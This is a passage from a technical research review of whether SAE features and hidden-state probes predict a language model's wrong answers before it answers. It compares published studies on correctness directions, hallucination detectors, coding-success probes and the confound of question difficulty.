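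The selected features also made as many right answers wrong as wrong answers right. They seem to affect which option the model chooses without favoring the correct one. At the last token of the prompt, where the model is about to choose a letter, they did no better than random features. Random features corrected 0.347% of wrong answers there and selected ones 0.159%, though these rates are based on 18 and 2 corrections.

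Nourbakhsh and colleagues also tested a rival method. Chen, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *HalluSAE*, describe false statements as a sudden transition inside the model. They measure how far the SAE features of an answer lie from the average for factual answers, and look for the layers where this distance grows. Within those layers they score each feature by how much it favours the wrong token over the right one:

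$$C_i = s_i \; d_i^\top \left(u_{\text{wrong}} - u_{\text{right}}\right)$$

Here $s_i$ is the feature's activity, $d_i$ is its direction, and $u$ is the direction in the hidden state that raises the score of a given token. A linear classifier takes the 100 features with the largest scores as input. On Gemma 2 9B, Chen and colleagues report better detection than earlier methods on two benchmarks, HaluEval and TriviaQA. They describe the selected features as mechanistically responsible for the errors.

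The audit applied this recipe to the Gemma 3 models at fixed layers, without the search for a transition, so it is not an exact replication. The 100 features chosen by the HalluSAE method had an average AUROC of 0.775, compared with 0.761 for a control set of 100 active features drawn at random. The chosen features were also far from specific to errors. The typical one was active on 58% of prompts, and 95.5% of those the classifier used failed the format filter in every setting where they appeared.

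When Nourbakhsh and colleagues edited these features at the last token, the balance between the right answer and the strongest wrong one shifted about seven times as much as when they edited random features. But the edits corrected 0.332% of wrong answers, compared with 0.347% for random features, so the larger shift did not make a correction more likely. If a hundred arbitrary features predict errors almost as well as a hundred carefully chosen ones, the information about coming errors is spread across much of the hidden state, and a probe that reads all of it has a better chance of predicting them than any single feature.

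## How well do probes on the whole hidden state predict success?

Probes trained on a model's whole hidden state can predict whether its answer will be correct before it starts answering. Their AUROCs are roughly 0.7 to 0.9 on new questions of the kind they were trained on, and range from nearly as high to no better than chance on other kinds.

### A correctness direction learned from trivia

The broadest test of a pre-answer probe comes from Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*. They used six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, which are the learned numbers that make up a model. For each question they stored the hidden state at the last token, let the model answer with its most probable tokens, and graded the answer. Their probe needs only two averages, the mean hidden state before right answers and the mean before wrong ones:

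$$w = \mu_{\text{right}} - \mu_{\text{wrong}}, \qquad \text{score}(h) = \frac{\left(h - \tfrac{1}{2}(\mu_{\text{right}} + \mu_{\text{wrong}})\right) \cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

The vector $w$ points from the typical state before a wrong answer to the typical state before a right one, and the score measures how far along that direction a new state lies. The researchers chose this probe to find out whether a single direction separates success from failure, though more flexible probes might predict better.

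They computed $w$ from TriviaQA, a large collection of quiz questions, and applied it unchanged to five other sets of questions. They compared it with two alternatives. The first was the model's stated confidence, the percentage it gave when asked how likely it was to answer correctly. The second was a classifier, also trained on TriviaQA, whose only input was a numerical summary of the question from a separate OpenAI model. The table gives the lowest and highest AUROC among the six models.

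| Test questions | Correctness direction | Stated confidence | Question text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (new questions) | 0.734–0.826 | 0.502–0.643 | 0.759–0.852 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.680–0.825 | 0.499–0.637 | 0.583–0.723 |
| Countries of cities | 0.732–0.880 | 0.500–0.758 | 0.663–0.710 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.586–0.770 | 0.500–0.665 | 0.568–0.638 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.782–0.858 | 0.499–0.913 | 0.337–0.528 |
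| GSM8K (school word problems) | 0.499–0.601 | 0.503–0.598 | 0.558–0.598 |

The direction transfers well to birth years, cities and arithmetic, but less well to medals. Finding the direction from about 160 labelled trivia questions gave robust results, and using 2,560 worked as well as using all 48,540.

Probes on the hidden state at the last token of the question perform poorly in the early layers, and their performance levels off around the middle of the model. On trivia, the best layer was 14 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B and 16 of 32 in Mistral 7B, but 76 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B.

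Outside GSM8K, the direction beat stated confidence in 29 of 30 comparisons. The exception was Llama 3.3 70B on arithmetic, where stated confidence reached 0.913 and the direction 0.835. In some of the other comparisons, stated confidence was a very weak predictor. For Llama 3.1 8B, it had an AUROC of 0.500 on both cities and medals, which suggests the model gave almost every question the same percentage.

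The text classifier is a stronger baseline. On trivia itself it beat the direction in five of the six models, and a more flexible version, built from decision trees, beat it in all six. Both versions lost most of their advantage on other datasets. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that the hidden state contains information about the model's own abilities that the text of a question lacks. However, their comparison changes both the input and the type of classifier. The decision trees did better than the simpler text classifier on trivia and worse on people and cities in every model, so simplicity seems to help transfer. The direction is a difference of averages, which is simpler still, and this may explain part of its success on new datasets. Applying the same method to the text summaries would have settled whether it does.

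### Answers of "I don't know"

Some models occasionally replied "I don't know", although the prompt asked for an answer in a fixed format. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues counted these replies as wrong. The hidden states before these replies lay at the far negative end of the direction, beyond those before ordinary wrong answers.

This result links the direction to the "unknown" features found by Ferrando and colleagues, which made a model refuse when it was steered with them. It also makes the AUROCs harder to interpret. These tests count a refusal as a failure, so a probe can raise its AUROC by predicting refusals, even if it detects no false statements. Flagging an answer that already says "I don't know" doesn't help an overseer.

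The extreme cases support the same interpretation. For Mistral 7B, the right answers with the highest scores included the birth years of Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein. The wrong answers with the highest scores included the birth year of A. A. Milne, which the model gave as 1892 instead of 1882. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues therefore suggest that the direction may represent confidence. If so, the signal that transfers between datasets could be the model's doubt rather than a sign of error.

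### Mathematics

On GSM8K the trivia direction barely beat guessing, and for the largest model its AUROC was 0.499. More training data did not help. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues read this as a sign that factual and arithmetic correctness have separate representations. But the same direction worked on simple arithmetic, so the presence of numbers cannot explain the failure. GSM8K problems take several steps, and the prompt made them harder than usual because its examples showed only the final number, which led the models to answer without writing out any working. They solved between 10.7% and 44.3% of the problems. The failure therefore concerns multi-step problems solved without written working, and it may not extend to mathematics in general.

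Two further results show that the hidden states did contain some information about success on GSM8K. First, a direction computed from GSM8K itself classified 65% to 67% of answers correctly, compared with 50% for the trivia direction. (These figures appear to give right and wrong answers equal weight, since always predicting failure would otherwise score much higher than 50%.) Second, the AUROC depended on the layer. In Llama 3.3 70B, it was 0.499 at layer 76, the best layer for trivia, and 0.625 at layer 32. Choosing the best layer for GSM8K in each model gave AUROCs of 0.548 to 0.678, although choosing a layer by its score on the test questions inflates the result.

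Lugoloobi and colleagues got better results by training their probes on mathematics and letting the models write out their working. Their pre-answer probes reached AUROCs of 0.74 to 0.86 on MATH, a set of competition problems, and 0.63 to 0.77 on GSM8K. Probes trained on MATH also worked on GSM8K, where their AUROC was at most about 0.05 lower than that of probes trained on GSM8K in six of seven model settings. Probes transferred less well from GSM8K to MATH, where AUROC fell by 0.05 to 0.08 for three ordinary Qwen models and by 0.15 to 0.31 for models trained to reason at length before answering.

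Lugoloobi and colleagues also report that longer reasoning makes success harder to predict. GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, lets the user set how much it reasons. From the low setting to the high one, the probe's average AUROC across three benchmarks fell from 0.78 to 0.64. Most of this drop comes from AIME 2025, a competition with only 30 problems. The model failed two of them at the high setting, so the AUROC depends entirely on where the probe ranked those two. The average over the other two benchmarks, MATH and GSM8K, fell only from 0.81 to 0.77. The same two failures explain why a non-linear probe seemed to recover the lost signal. It did better than the linear probe on AIME but worse on MATH and GSM8K.

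A larger test suggests that part of the decline is real. On 2,975 problems from the AMC, another school competition, the probe's AUROC fell from 0.79 to 0.69. This may be because extra reasoning adds steps whose outcome the initial hidden state cannot contain.

### Code before the model writes it

Pre-answer probes can also predict whether a model's code will work. On LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming problems, Lugoloobi and colleagues' probes had AUROCs between 0.67 and 0.91, depending on the model. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026) examined how much of such a signal comes from the length of the prompt. A Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters attempted 444 problems from the same benchmark, and its first program passed the tests on 178 of them. Di Cicco took the hidden state at the last token of the prompt and reduced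 it to the main directions in which the states varied. In each of 50 random splits, Di Cicco trained a linear classifier on 80% of the problems and chose the layer using only those problems. The average AUROC on the remaining problems was 0.881.

The length of the prompt is an obvious confound, because problems with long descriptions tend to be harder. The number of tokens alone predicted success with an AUROC of 0.657. To remove its influence, Di Cicco fitted a straight line for each number $h_j$ in the hidden state, predicting it from the prompt length $L$, and kept only the remainder:

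$$\tilde{h}_j = h_j - (a_j + b_j L)$$

Prompt length cannot account for most of the signal. A probe still reached 0.842 when trained on what remained of the hidden state after subtracting the linear effect of prompt length from each entry. This subtraction leaves non-linear effects of length in place, but three non-linear models given only the length did no better than 0.657.

The probe may instead mostly detect whether a problem is easy, medium or hard, since the 444 problems include all three levels and Di Cicco did not control for this label. It may also respond to the topic or wording. Lugoloobi and colleagues tested a classifier on LiveCodeBench that used only word counts, weighted towards rare words. It predicted the success of three small models with AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.86, about the same as Di Cicco's 0.842. Their models differed from Di Cicco's, and they counted a problem as solved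 if any of five attempts passed, so the results are only roughly comparable. They still show that a classifier can reach a high AUROC on this benchmark without access to the model.

Di Cicco stopped each program at 1,024 tokens, so a model that needed more tokens would have failed even if its approach was right. The probe could then score well by predicting which problems need long answers. The model may also have seen some of the problems in training. Lugoloobi and colleagues guarded against this by using each model's release date to divide the problems, but Di Cicco does not report doing so.

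The published margin of error, plus or minus 0.008, is also too narrow for new problems, because it measures how the average varies across 50 splits of the same 444 problems. A standard approximation for an AUROC of this size, with 178 successes and 266 failures, gives a margin of about 0.03. With that margin, the AUROC is still far above chance, but the difference between 0.881 and 0.842 is uncertain.

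### Detectors that recognise the task

Probes that read the hidden state after an answer have more information to use, but they too can score well for the wrong reason. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined several probes designed to detect hallucinations, defined here as statements that the supplied source material does not support. The usual benchmark, RAGTruth, combines three tasks: answering questions from a passage, summarising news, and describing a business from a structured record.

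One leading detector, ReDeEP, measures how much a model draws on the supplied text and how much on its own memory. On Llama 2 7B's responses, its AUROC was 0.732 across the whole benchmark, but within individual tasks it was only 0.636 for questions, 0.577 for summaries and 0.395 for business descriptions. The overall figure is higher than all three because the tasks have very different hallucination rates. Human annotators found hallucinations in 86% of the business descriptions, 52% of the answers to questions and 46% of the summaries. A detector can therefore rank many pairs of responses correctly just by recognising a business description.

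Dubanowska and colleagues built a rule that flags every business description and nothing else. Its AUROC was 0.712. They also showed that a linear probe could identify these prompts perfectly from the hidden state. They retrained Azaria and Mitchell's classifier on the benchmark and found the same weakness as in ReDeEP. Its AUROC was 0.749 overall but between 0.548 and 0.596 within each task.

They then trained detectors on RAGTruth and tested them on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. The table compares these detectors with ones trained on SQuAD, again for Llama 2 7B.

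| Detector, tested on SQuAD | Trained on RAGTruth | Trained on SQuAD |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.514 | 0.686 |
| Random forest (many decision trees) | 0.503 | 0.658 |
| Classifier on SAE features | 0.485 | 0.668 |

The business descriptions cannot explain all of this, because detectors trained only on RAGTruth's question-answering part, which closely resembles SQuAD, also had AUROCs between 0.49 and 0.51. Differences in labelling may explain some of it. Human annotators labelled the answers in RAGTruth, while for SQuAD the researchers had another language model compare each answer with a reference. If the two methods differ in what they count as a hallucination, a detector trained on one set of labels will do worse on the other even if it reads the hidden state correctly.

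### Transfer between kinds of unanswerable question

SAE features might transfer better than probes, because nobody fits their directions to a particular dataset. Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* on answerability, meaning whether a question has an answer that the model could give. Answerability matters for failure prediction because a model that answers an unanswerable question is almost certainly wrong. It still differs from correctness, since a model can fail on an answerable question and can recognise an unanswerable one.

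They collected 2,000 questions from SQuAD, half of them unanswerable from the accompanying passage, and searched about 131,000 features of Gemma 2 for the ones that best separated the two halves. They also trained a linear probe on the hidden state. On new SQuAD questions, the probe classified about 90% correctly and the best features about 80%.

Then they applied both to four other datasets. One had similar questions about short passages, and another had yes-or-no questions. The third had equations to complete, some of which contained a variable with no given value. The last had questions about the ages of famous actors and of people with made-up names.

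No method did well on every test. At the later of the two layers tested, the probe and several features worked well on equations. A few features matched the probe on the short passages, and some clearly beat it on the question about ages, where the probe did badly. The features did badly on yes-or-no questions. Most results were worse at the earlier layer. Combining up to five features improved accuracy on SQuAD, but the combinations transferred no better than the best single feature.

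When Heindrich and colleagues searched each of the other datasets separately, they found features that classified more than 80% of its questions correctly. The search on SQuAD had selected different features. The dictionary therefore contained useful features for every dataset, but accuracy on SQuAD poorly predicted which features would work on the others.

Heindrich and colleagues trained ten probes on different samples of SQuAD questions. The probes' directions were very similar, but their accuracy on the other datasets varied widely. Small differences that hardly matter on the training task can determine whether a probe works on a new one.

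### What a fall to chance means

When a probe drops to an AUROC of 0.5 on a new task, it is tempting to conclude that the model has no information about success there. A simple geometric model shows why this does not follow. Suppose that on the new task, hidden states before right and wrong answers form two equally wide, bell-shaped clouds. The best direction for separating them runs from the centre of one to the centre of the other. If the old probe's direction is at an angle $\theta$ to this line, then

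$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{old probe}} = \Phi\!\left(\cos\theta \cdot \Phi^{-1}(\text{AUROC}_{\text{best}})\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the best probe for the new task has an AUROC of 0.85, an old probe at 60 degrees to it has 0.70 and one at 75 degrees has 0.61. At 90 degrees the old probe is at chance, although the signal is as strong as before. At 120 degrees its AUROC is 0.30, well below chance.

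In a space with thousands of dimensions, two unrelated directions are almost always close to 90 degrees apart. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that the correctness directions from their smaller datasets were mostly perpendicular. The exceptions were the directions for cities and notable people, which were closer to each other and to the trivia direction.

Researchers can train a new probe on the new task to find out whether the signal is missing or has a different direction. In the studies above, this usually works. Detectors trained on SQuAD reached 0.66 to 0.69 where the transferred ones were at chance, and even on GSM8K a direction computed from the same kind of problem did better than chance. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) report a similar pattern in *The Confidence Manifold* for 11 models with up to 14 billion parameters. Their probes read a question together with a proposed answer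 and judge whether the answer is correct. Probes trained on one dataset had AUROCs of only 0.39 to 0.66 on others, but training on several datasets together raised this to between 0.73 and 0.91. One direction can therefore work for several datasets, even if no single dataset is enough to find it.

Even if a new probe predicts success well, it may have learned a shortcut that works only on the new dataset, just as detectors on RAGTruth could exploit the task. If so, good probes for ten tasks would show only that success has ten different correlates in the hidden state, not that the model represents success. A probe that transfers is better evidence, because a shortcut is less likely to work on both datasets.

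Transfer can also fail in only one direction. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) describes probes that predict whether a model will endorse its own answer when asked to check it, rather than whether the answer is correct. A probe trained on a test of logical relations between sentences had an AUROC of 0.934 on trivia, but a probe trained on trivia had an AUROC of 0.587 on the sentence test. Testing only the second direction would have suggested that the two tasks have almost nothing in common.

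### How far transfer reaches

Results on transfer disagree in large part because some studies test probes on tasks much less like the training data than others do. Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, found that no two of the papers they surveyed used the same combination of new datasets, and that 54% tried only one type of change. They trained more than 2,000 probes on two models and made the test conditions progressively less like the training data. Their probes used the answer as well as the question. They scored the probes on a scale where guessing gets 0 and a perfect ranking gets 1.

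For short answers from Llama 3.1 8B, Azaria and Mitchell's probe at a middle layer scored 0.63 when trained and tested on the same dataset. The score fell to 0.46 when the probe was trained on a broad mix of other datasets, some from the same task, to 0.35 with several datasets from a different task, and to 0.32 with a single dataset from a different task. The probability that the model assigned to its own answer, which needs no training, scored 0.57 throughout. For long answers, the probe scored 0.32 when trained and tested on the same dataset, and between 0.03 and 0.12 when trained on other datasets. Grading the long answers with a language model instead of an automatic consistency score made the drop smaller, so the choice of label affects apparent transfer here too.

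Probes often seem to transfer between similar tasks, though weakly. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) tests probes on 25 reasoning tasks, reading hidden states while a model writes out its reasoning. Transfer was above chance for 587 of 600 pairs of different tasks. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average AUROC was 0.71 between tasks of the same type, such as two temporal ones, and 0.65 between types. Transfer to and from arithmetic was weaker, at 0.55 to 0.63. According to *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026), Orgad and colleagues (2025) found that probes transfer between similar skills but not between very different ones.

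How well a probe transfers to new datasets also depends on the model, so a result from one model family is weak evidence about another. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) tested a probe for correctness across three datasets without retraining it. In a Llama model, the probe kept 81% of its advantage over always guessing the more common outcome. In a Gemma model, the probe had a larger advantage on the original datasets than in a Qwen model, but after transfer it did worse on average than always guessing the more common outcome.

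All of this evidence comes from models much smaller than the current best. Llama 3.3 70B is the largest in these studies, and most of the others have fewer than 15 billion parameters. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found the most consistent transfer in Llama 3.3 70B, where the probe had an AUROC of 0.770 on Olympic medals, compared with at most 0.680 in the smaller models. This could mean that larger models have a more general correctness direction, but it is only one model, and the results for GPT-OSS-20B suggest that longer reasoning makes success harder to predict.

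No laboratory seems to have published a test of correctness probes on a frontier model in 2026. The closest work is *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study of probes that detect attempts to misuse Gemini models. The researchers found that existing designs did not transfer well from short inputs to long ones, and they proposed new designs to handle the change. A correctness probe in a deployed system would have to handle the same variety of inputs.

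## Does question difficulty explain what the probes find?

Question difficulty largely explains what the probes find. The AUROCs in the previous section come from test sets that mix easy and hard questions, and on such sets a score that reflects only difficulty can match or beat a probe. A model's hidden states also seem to contain some information about its own chances of answering correctly that other models' hidden states lack. So far this effect is small and has appeared clearly only on factual questions.

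### Three quantities behind a wrong answer

Shi and Assunção attribute a failed run to a hard task, a weak model or a bad attempt. Telling these causes apart requires knowing how hard the question is in general, how often the model succeeds on it, and what happened in that one attempt.

Test designers estimate general difficulty with item response theory, which models the chance that solver $s$ solves question $q$ as

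$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(a_q(\theta_s - b_q)\big)$$

Here $\theta_s$ is the solver's ability, $b_q$ is the question's difficulty, and $a_q$ sets how sharply the question separates strong solvers from weak ones. In the simplest version, $a_q$ is the same for every question, so all solvers find the same questions hardest. A real model's success rates can depart from this order, and those departures are the part specific to that model.

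General difficulty also depends on who is solving the problems. In *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026) compared human difficulty ratings for two sets of 500 competition mathematics problems with the share of eight language models that failed each problem. The rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated, was 0.35 on one set and 0.54 on the other. Eight models give only a rough estimate of difficulty, which lowers the correlation, but people and models probably do differ in which problems are hard for them.

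Shi and Assunção estimated how much each of the three quantities matters for coding agents. They used a public collection in which two Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, each attempted 522 software issues at least four times. Issue difficulty accounted for 53% of the variation in outcomes, and differences between repeated runs of the same model on the same issue accounted for 42%. Only 4.6% came from one model being better on particular issues. Two models from the same family probably have similar strengths, so this share may be larger for less related models.

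### Why pooled scores mostly compare different questions

In Shi and Assunção's toy case, with success rates of 90% on easy questions and 10% on hard ones, a difficulty score has a pooled AUROC of 0.90 but a within-question AUROC of 0.50. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example with the same success rates, in which a coding agent attempted two tasks ten times each and solved one nine times and the other once. Scoring every attempt by its task's failure rate again gives a pooled AUROC of 0.90. Only 18 of the 100 possible pairs of a failed and a successful attempt come from the same task.

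The general formula is

$$A_{\text{pooled}} = w\,A_{\text{within}} + (1-w)\,A_{\text{between}}$$

where $w$ is the share of failure–success pairs in which both attempts answer the same question. With two tasks, $w$ is 18%. If we extend the toy case to $N$ questions, half of them easy, with equally many attempts at each, $w$ is about $0.36/N$. For 500 questions that is 0.07%, and Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found the same share in a real collection of 500 tasks with ten attempts each.

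At that share, a predictor that went from guessing to ranking attempts perfectly within every question would gain less than 0.0004 in pooled AUROC from those pairs. A real signal about the attempt could still raise the pooled figure, because it would also help to rank attempts at different questions. But the pooled figure alone cannot show whether such a signal exists.

Difficulty alone predicts failure very well on real data. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues scored 80,036 coding-agent runs by how often the same model failed in its other attempts at the same task, and got a pooled AUROC of 0.945. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* applies the same idea to 192,315 mathematics solutions from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. For 92% of the problems there was only one other solution, so the score was whether that solution was right. The AUROC was still 0.873, higher than that of most of the pre-answer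 probes in the previous section.

These scores use the outcomes of other attempts, which a probe does not have, so they show that a probe could score this high by detecting difficulty, but not that it does. In a more direct test from the same study, a predictor that used only a problem's difficulty level, its topic, simple counts from its text and the identity of the model had an AUROC of 0.83 on new problems. Adding fifteen summaries of the model's hidden states and output probabilities over the first 512 tokens raised this to 0.85. With only 17 test problems and two models, the 95% interval for the gain ran from −0.05 to +0.17, so the test cannot rule out a useful signal.

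Comparing several attempts at the same question is a stronger control for difficulty. *Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories* (2026) reports that the AUROC of correctness predictors drops sharply with this control.

### The best that a pre-answer probe can do

Because all sampled attempts at a question start from the same hidden state, a pre-answer probe gives each question a single score, and it is possible to work out which scores would be best. Take two questions with success rates $p_1 > p_2$, and one attempt at each. The pair affects the AUROC only if one attempt succeeds and the other fails, and the two ways this can happen differ in probability by

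$$p_1(1-p_2) - p_2(1-p_1) = p_1 - p_2 > 0$$

If a model answers one of two questions correctly and fails the other, the failure is more likely to be on the question with the lower success rate. Ranking all questions by success rate therefore makes the best choice for every pair, and no pre-answer probe can have a higher expected AUROC, however large the model or flexible the probe.

How high this ceiling lies depends on the test questions.

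| Success rates in the test set | Highest expected AUROC |
|---|---|
| 50% on every question | 0.50 |
| 70% on half, 30% on the other half | 0.70 |
| Spread evenly from 0% to 100% | 0.83 |
| 90% on half, 10% on the other half | 0.90 |
| Either 0% or 100% on every question | 1.00 |

An AUROC of 0.70 could be the highest possible score on one test set and a mediocre one on another. The ceiling also depends on how researchers define success. For example, they might grade a vote among five samples, counting it as right when at least three of the samples are right. Success rates of 70% and 30% would then become 84% and 16%, and the ceiling would rise from 0.70 to 0.84.

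Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025) aim for this ceiling directly. In *The LLM Already Knows*, they trained a function that estimates the expected quality of a model's output from its hidden state at any point during generation. Applied to the state before the first answer token, the function estimates how well the model will do on average.

Greedy decoding, in which the model always takes its most probable next token, removes the ceiling because every success rate is then either 0 or 1. The benefit is hard to see in the results. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model, Lugoloobi and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.84 for greedy answers and 0.76 for votes among five samples, and suggest that greedy answers are a less noisy target. Most of this gap comes from a 30-problem competition, where the model's greedy answers were right on only two problems. On the 5,000 problems of MATH,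 the AUROC was 0.837 for greedy answers and 0.838 for votes.

Greedy decoding also makes difficulty harder to control for. The model gives the same answer every time, so researchers cannot compare a right answer with a wrong one to the same question. Instead, they have mainly held difficulty fixed by comparing the model with other models.

### What coding-agent predictors detect

Shi and Assunção tested the difficulty confound on 500 real software issues from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. Seven recent models had attempted each issue once, and 994 of the 3,492 runs had failed. The researchers trained predictors on the text of partial runs (the agent's reasoning, commands and tool outputs), leaving out the identity of the issue and the model. Most predictors were simple classifiers based on word counts, and a few were small language models. The researchers measured each issue's difficulty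 as the share of 16 other models that failed it.

The table gives results for the 2,840 runs that were still going after 20 steps. Because each model attempted each issue only once, the within-issue column compares different models on the same issue.

| Score | Pooled AUROC | Within-issue AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Issue difficulty | 0.924 | 0.500 |
| Identity of the model | 0.567 | 0.724 |
| Difficulty and identity | 0.929 | 0.718 |
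| Text of the last eight steps | 0.624 | 0.604 |
| Text of the whole run so far | 0.630 | 0.610 |

Of the 494,109 failure–success pairs behind the pooled figures, 99.66% compare different issues. Difficulty alone far outperforms the predictors based on the run. Within an issue, the text predicts which run failed, but less well than the model's name does. The predictors seem to have learned which models are weaker. They ranked pairs correctly 68% to 69% of the time when the weaker of two models failed, but only about 42% of the time when the stronger one failed. A predictor that detected trouble in the run should have done better than chance in both cases.

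Adding the text predictors to difficulty and model identity did not measurably improve pooled AUROC. In all 18 versions that Shi and Assunção tried, the change was statistically equivalent to zero, using a margin of 0.02 that they had set in advance. This result applies only to these predictors, which were weak to begin with. A better method of analyzing the same text might extract more useful information.

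The predictors read only text, so the study shows how strong the difficulty confound is but does not test whether hidden states contain information beyond difficulty.

The confound matters to anyone who acts on an alarm. In the toy case, 90% of failures are on hard questions, where a retry succeeds one time in ten. An alarm based on difficulty flags exactly these failures and misses the ones on easy questions, where a retry would succeed nine times in ten.

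### Do other models' hidden states predict as well?

If a probe detects only how hard a question is, it should work just as well on another model's hidden states. Researchers can use this comparison as a control, even with greedy decoding.

Earlier work had suggested that models have no advantage in predicting their own success. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, trained whole language models, instead of probes, to predict which MMLU exam questions a model would get right. From the question alone, Llama 3 70B predicted its own success with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen2.5 72B predicted Llama's with 78.2%. But Llama answers about 78% of MMLU questions correctly, so always predicting "right" would have been about as accurate, which weakens the comparison.

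Xiao and colleagues also trained one 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on eight models' records of right and wrong answers, showing it the answers as well as the questions. On average, its AUROC was 0.041 higher than that of predictors trained on a single model's record. It even predicted the success of the Qwen model it was built from better than a version trained only on that model's record, with an AUROC of 0.867 against 0.835. The researchers conclude that predicting correctness is a skill that transfers between models and depends little on introspection.

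Ashuach and colleagues argue that this conclusion may be premature. They tested Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on three sets of factual questions and two of mathematics problems, using greedy decoding. For each model, they trained a self-probe, which predicts the model's success from its own hidden states at the end of the question. They also trained external probes, which predict the same outcomes from the hidden states of another model reading the same question. One of the external models was built only to produce numerical summaries of text.

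On the full test sets, self-probes had no general advantage over external probes. External probes matched them in mathematics for all three models, and on factual questions for Qwen and Llama. Gemma's self-probe was slightly better on factual questions, but Gemma's hidden states were usually also the best external source for predicting the other two models. Its advantage may therefore come from generally better representations of the questions.

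The models were either both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics questions. This agreement could hide private information. Suppose Gemma's hidden state contains a signal that Gemma has recalled the relevant fact. Because Llama usually succeeds when Gemma does, the signal also predicts Llama's success, so a probe on Gemma's states can match one on Llama's own states.

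To remove this effect, Ashuach and colleagues tested the same probes only on questions where one of the two models was right and the other wrong. On factual questions, the self-probe beat the best external probe by about 5%, and it did so in all nine combinations of model and dataset. On mathematics questions, there was no gap between them.

The 5% is not a difference in AUROC. It is the share of the remaining distance to a perfect score that the self-probe closes:

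$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{A_{\text{self}} - A_{\text{external}}}{1 - A_{\text{external}}}$$

The raw differences are smaller. Ashuach and colleagues give exact figures for a later version of the test, which added a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model as another external source. For the three original models, the self-probe's advantage on factual questions averaged 0.015 to 0.034 across layers and was larger at the best layers, up to 0.081.

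The published figures also allow a rough estimate of the AUROCs. For Gemma on TriviaQA, an advantage of 0.034 closed 6.8% of the gap, so the external probe scored about 0.50 and the self-probe about 0.53. Across the factual datasets, the same calculation puts the self-probes at roughly 0.50 to 0.57 on the disputed questions, compared with 0.74 to 0.80 on the full test sets. When the general difficulty that two models share no longer helps, the self-probe is only slightly better than guessing. Some of this drop is expected, because models tend to disagree on borderline questions, which are hard to predict anyway.

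The test may also overstate the self-probe's advantage. On the disputed questions, one model is right exactly when the other is wrong, so signs in the external model's hidden state that it will succeed are signs that the other model will fail. The external probe does worse on these questions because it learned from the full set to treat such signs as predicting the other model's success. Ashuach and colleagues cite the external probes' steeper decline as evidence that disputed questions are not simply harder for every probe, but the reversed signal could explain part of that decline. Still, the signal can only reverse if hidden states contain information specific to one model, so the evidence that such information exists is stronger than the evidence for how much there is.

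Two further results fit the idea that this information concerns memory. The factual gap was near zero in the early layers and became reliably positive from about layers 10 to 15 onwards, where models are thought to retrieve facts. When the researchers gave the model only the names and nouns from each question, probes kept 54% to 75% of their advantage over chance on the factual datasets, so familiarity with the topic seems to account for much of the signal. Kadavath and colleagues' early comparison of two models also found a small model-specific effect on trivia, of about six percentage points.

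The evidence for "no gap" in mathematics is mixed. On MATH, self-probes and external probes were nearly equal across thousands of disputed problems. On GSM1K, a set of school word problems, external probes were ahead by 0.09 to 0.145 at the best layers, but each pair of models had only 142 to 216 disputed problems. These models also wrote out their working before answering, so success depended partly on steps that no model had taken when the probe read its state.

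### Human difficulty and a model's own success rate

Ashuach and colleagues' result for mathematics seems to conflict with that of Lugoloobi and colleagues, who find that models encode how difficult a problem is for them before they start solving it. Much of the disagreement arises because the two studies compare the model with different things.

Lugoloobi and colleagues build on *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (Lugoloobi and Russell, 2025), which trained linear probes on 60 models to predict difficulty ratings. For problems from the AMC, a school mathematics competition, the ratings came from students' results, and the best probe's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.88 with them. For GSM8K, the ratings came from other language models' results, and the best correlation was 0.58. Lugoloobi and Russell infer that models encode difficulty for humans better than difficulty for models.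 But the two kinds of rating were for different problems, and GSM8K covers a much narrower range of difficulty than the AMC does. Neither rating measures whether the probed model itself succeeds.

Human difficulty ratings are easy to read from hidden states. *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a linear probe sorts the problems in DeepMath, a mathematics collection, into clear levels of difficulty.

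Lugoloobi and colleagues removed the mismatch by applying both kinds of label to the same AMC problems. They trained one probe to predict the human rating and another to predict the model's own success rate, and compared both with a classifier that used only weighted word counts. The figures are rank correlations and include GPT-OSS-20B at its lowest and highest reasoning settings.

| | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | GPT-OSS-20B, low | GPT-OSS-20B, high |
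|---|---|---|---|
| Human difficulty, hidden state | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Human difficulty, word counts | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Own success rate, hidden state | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| Own success rate, word counts | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.25 |

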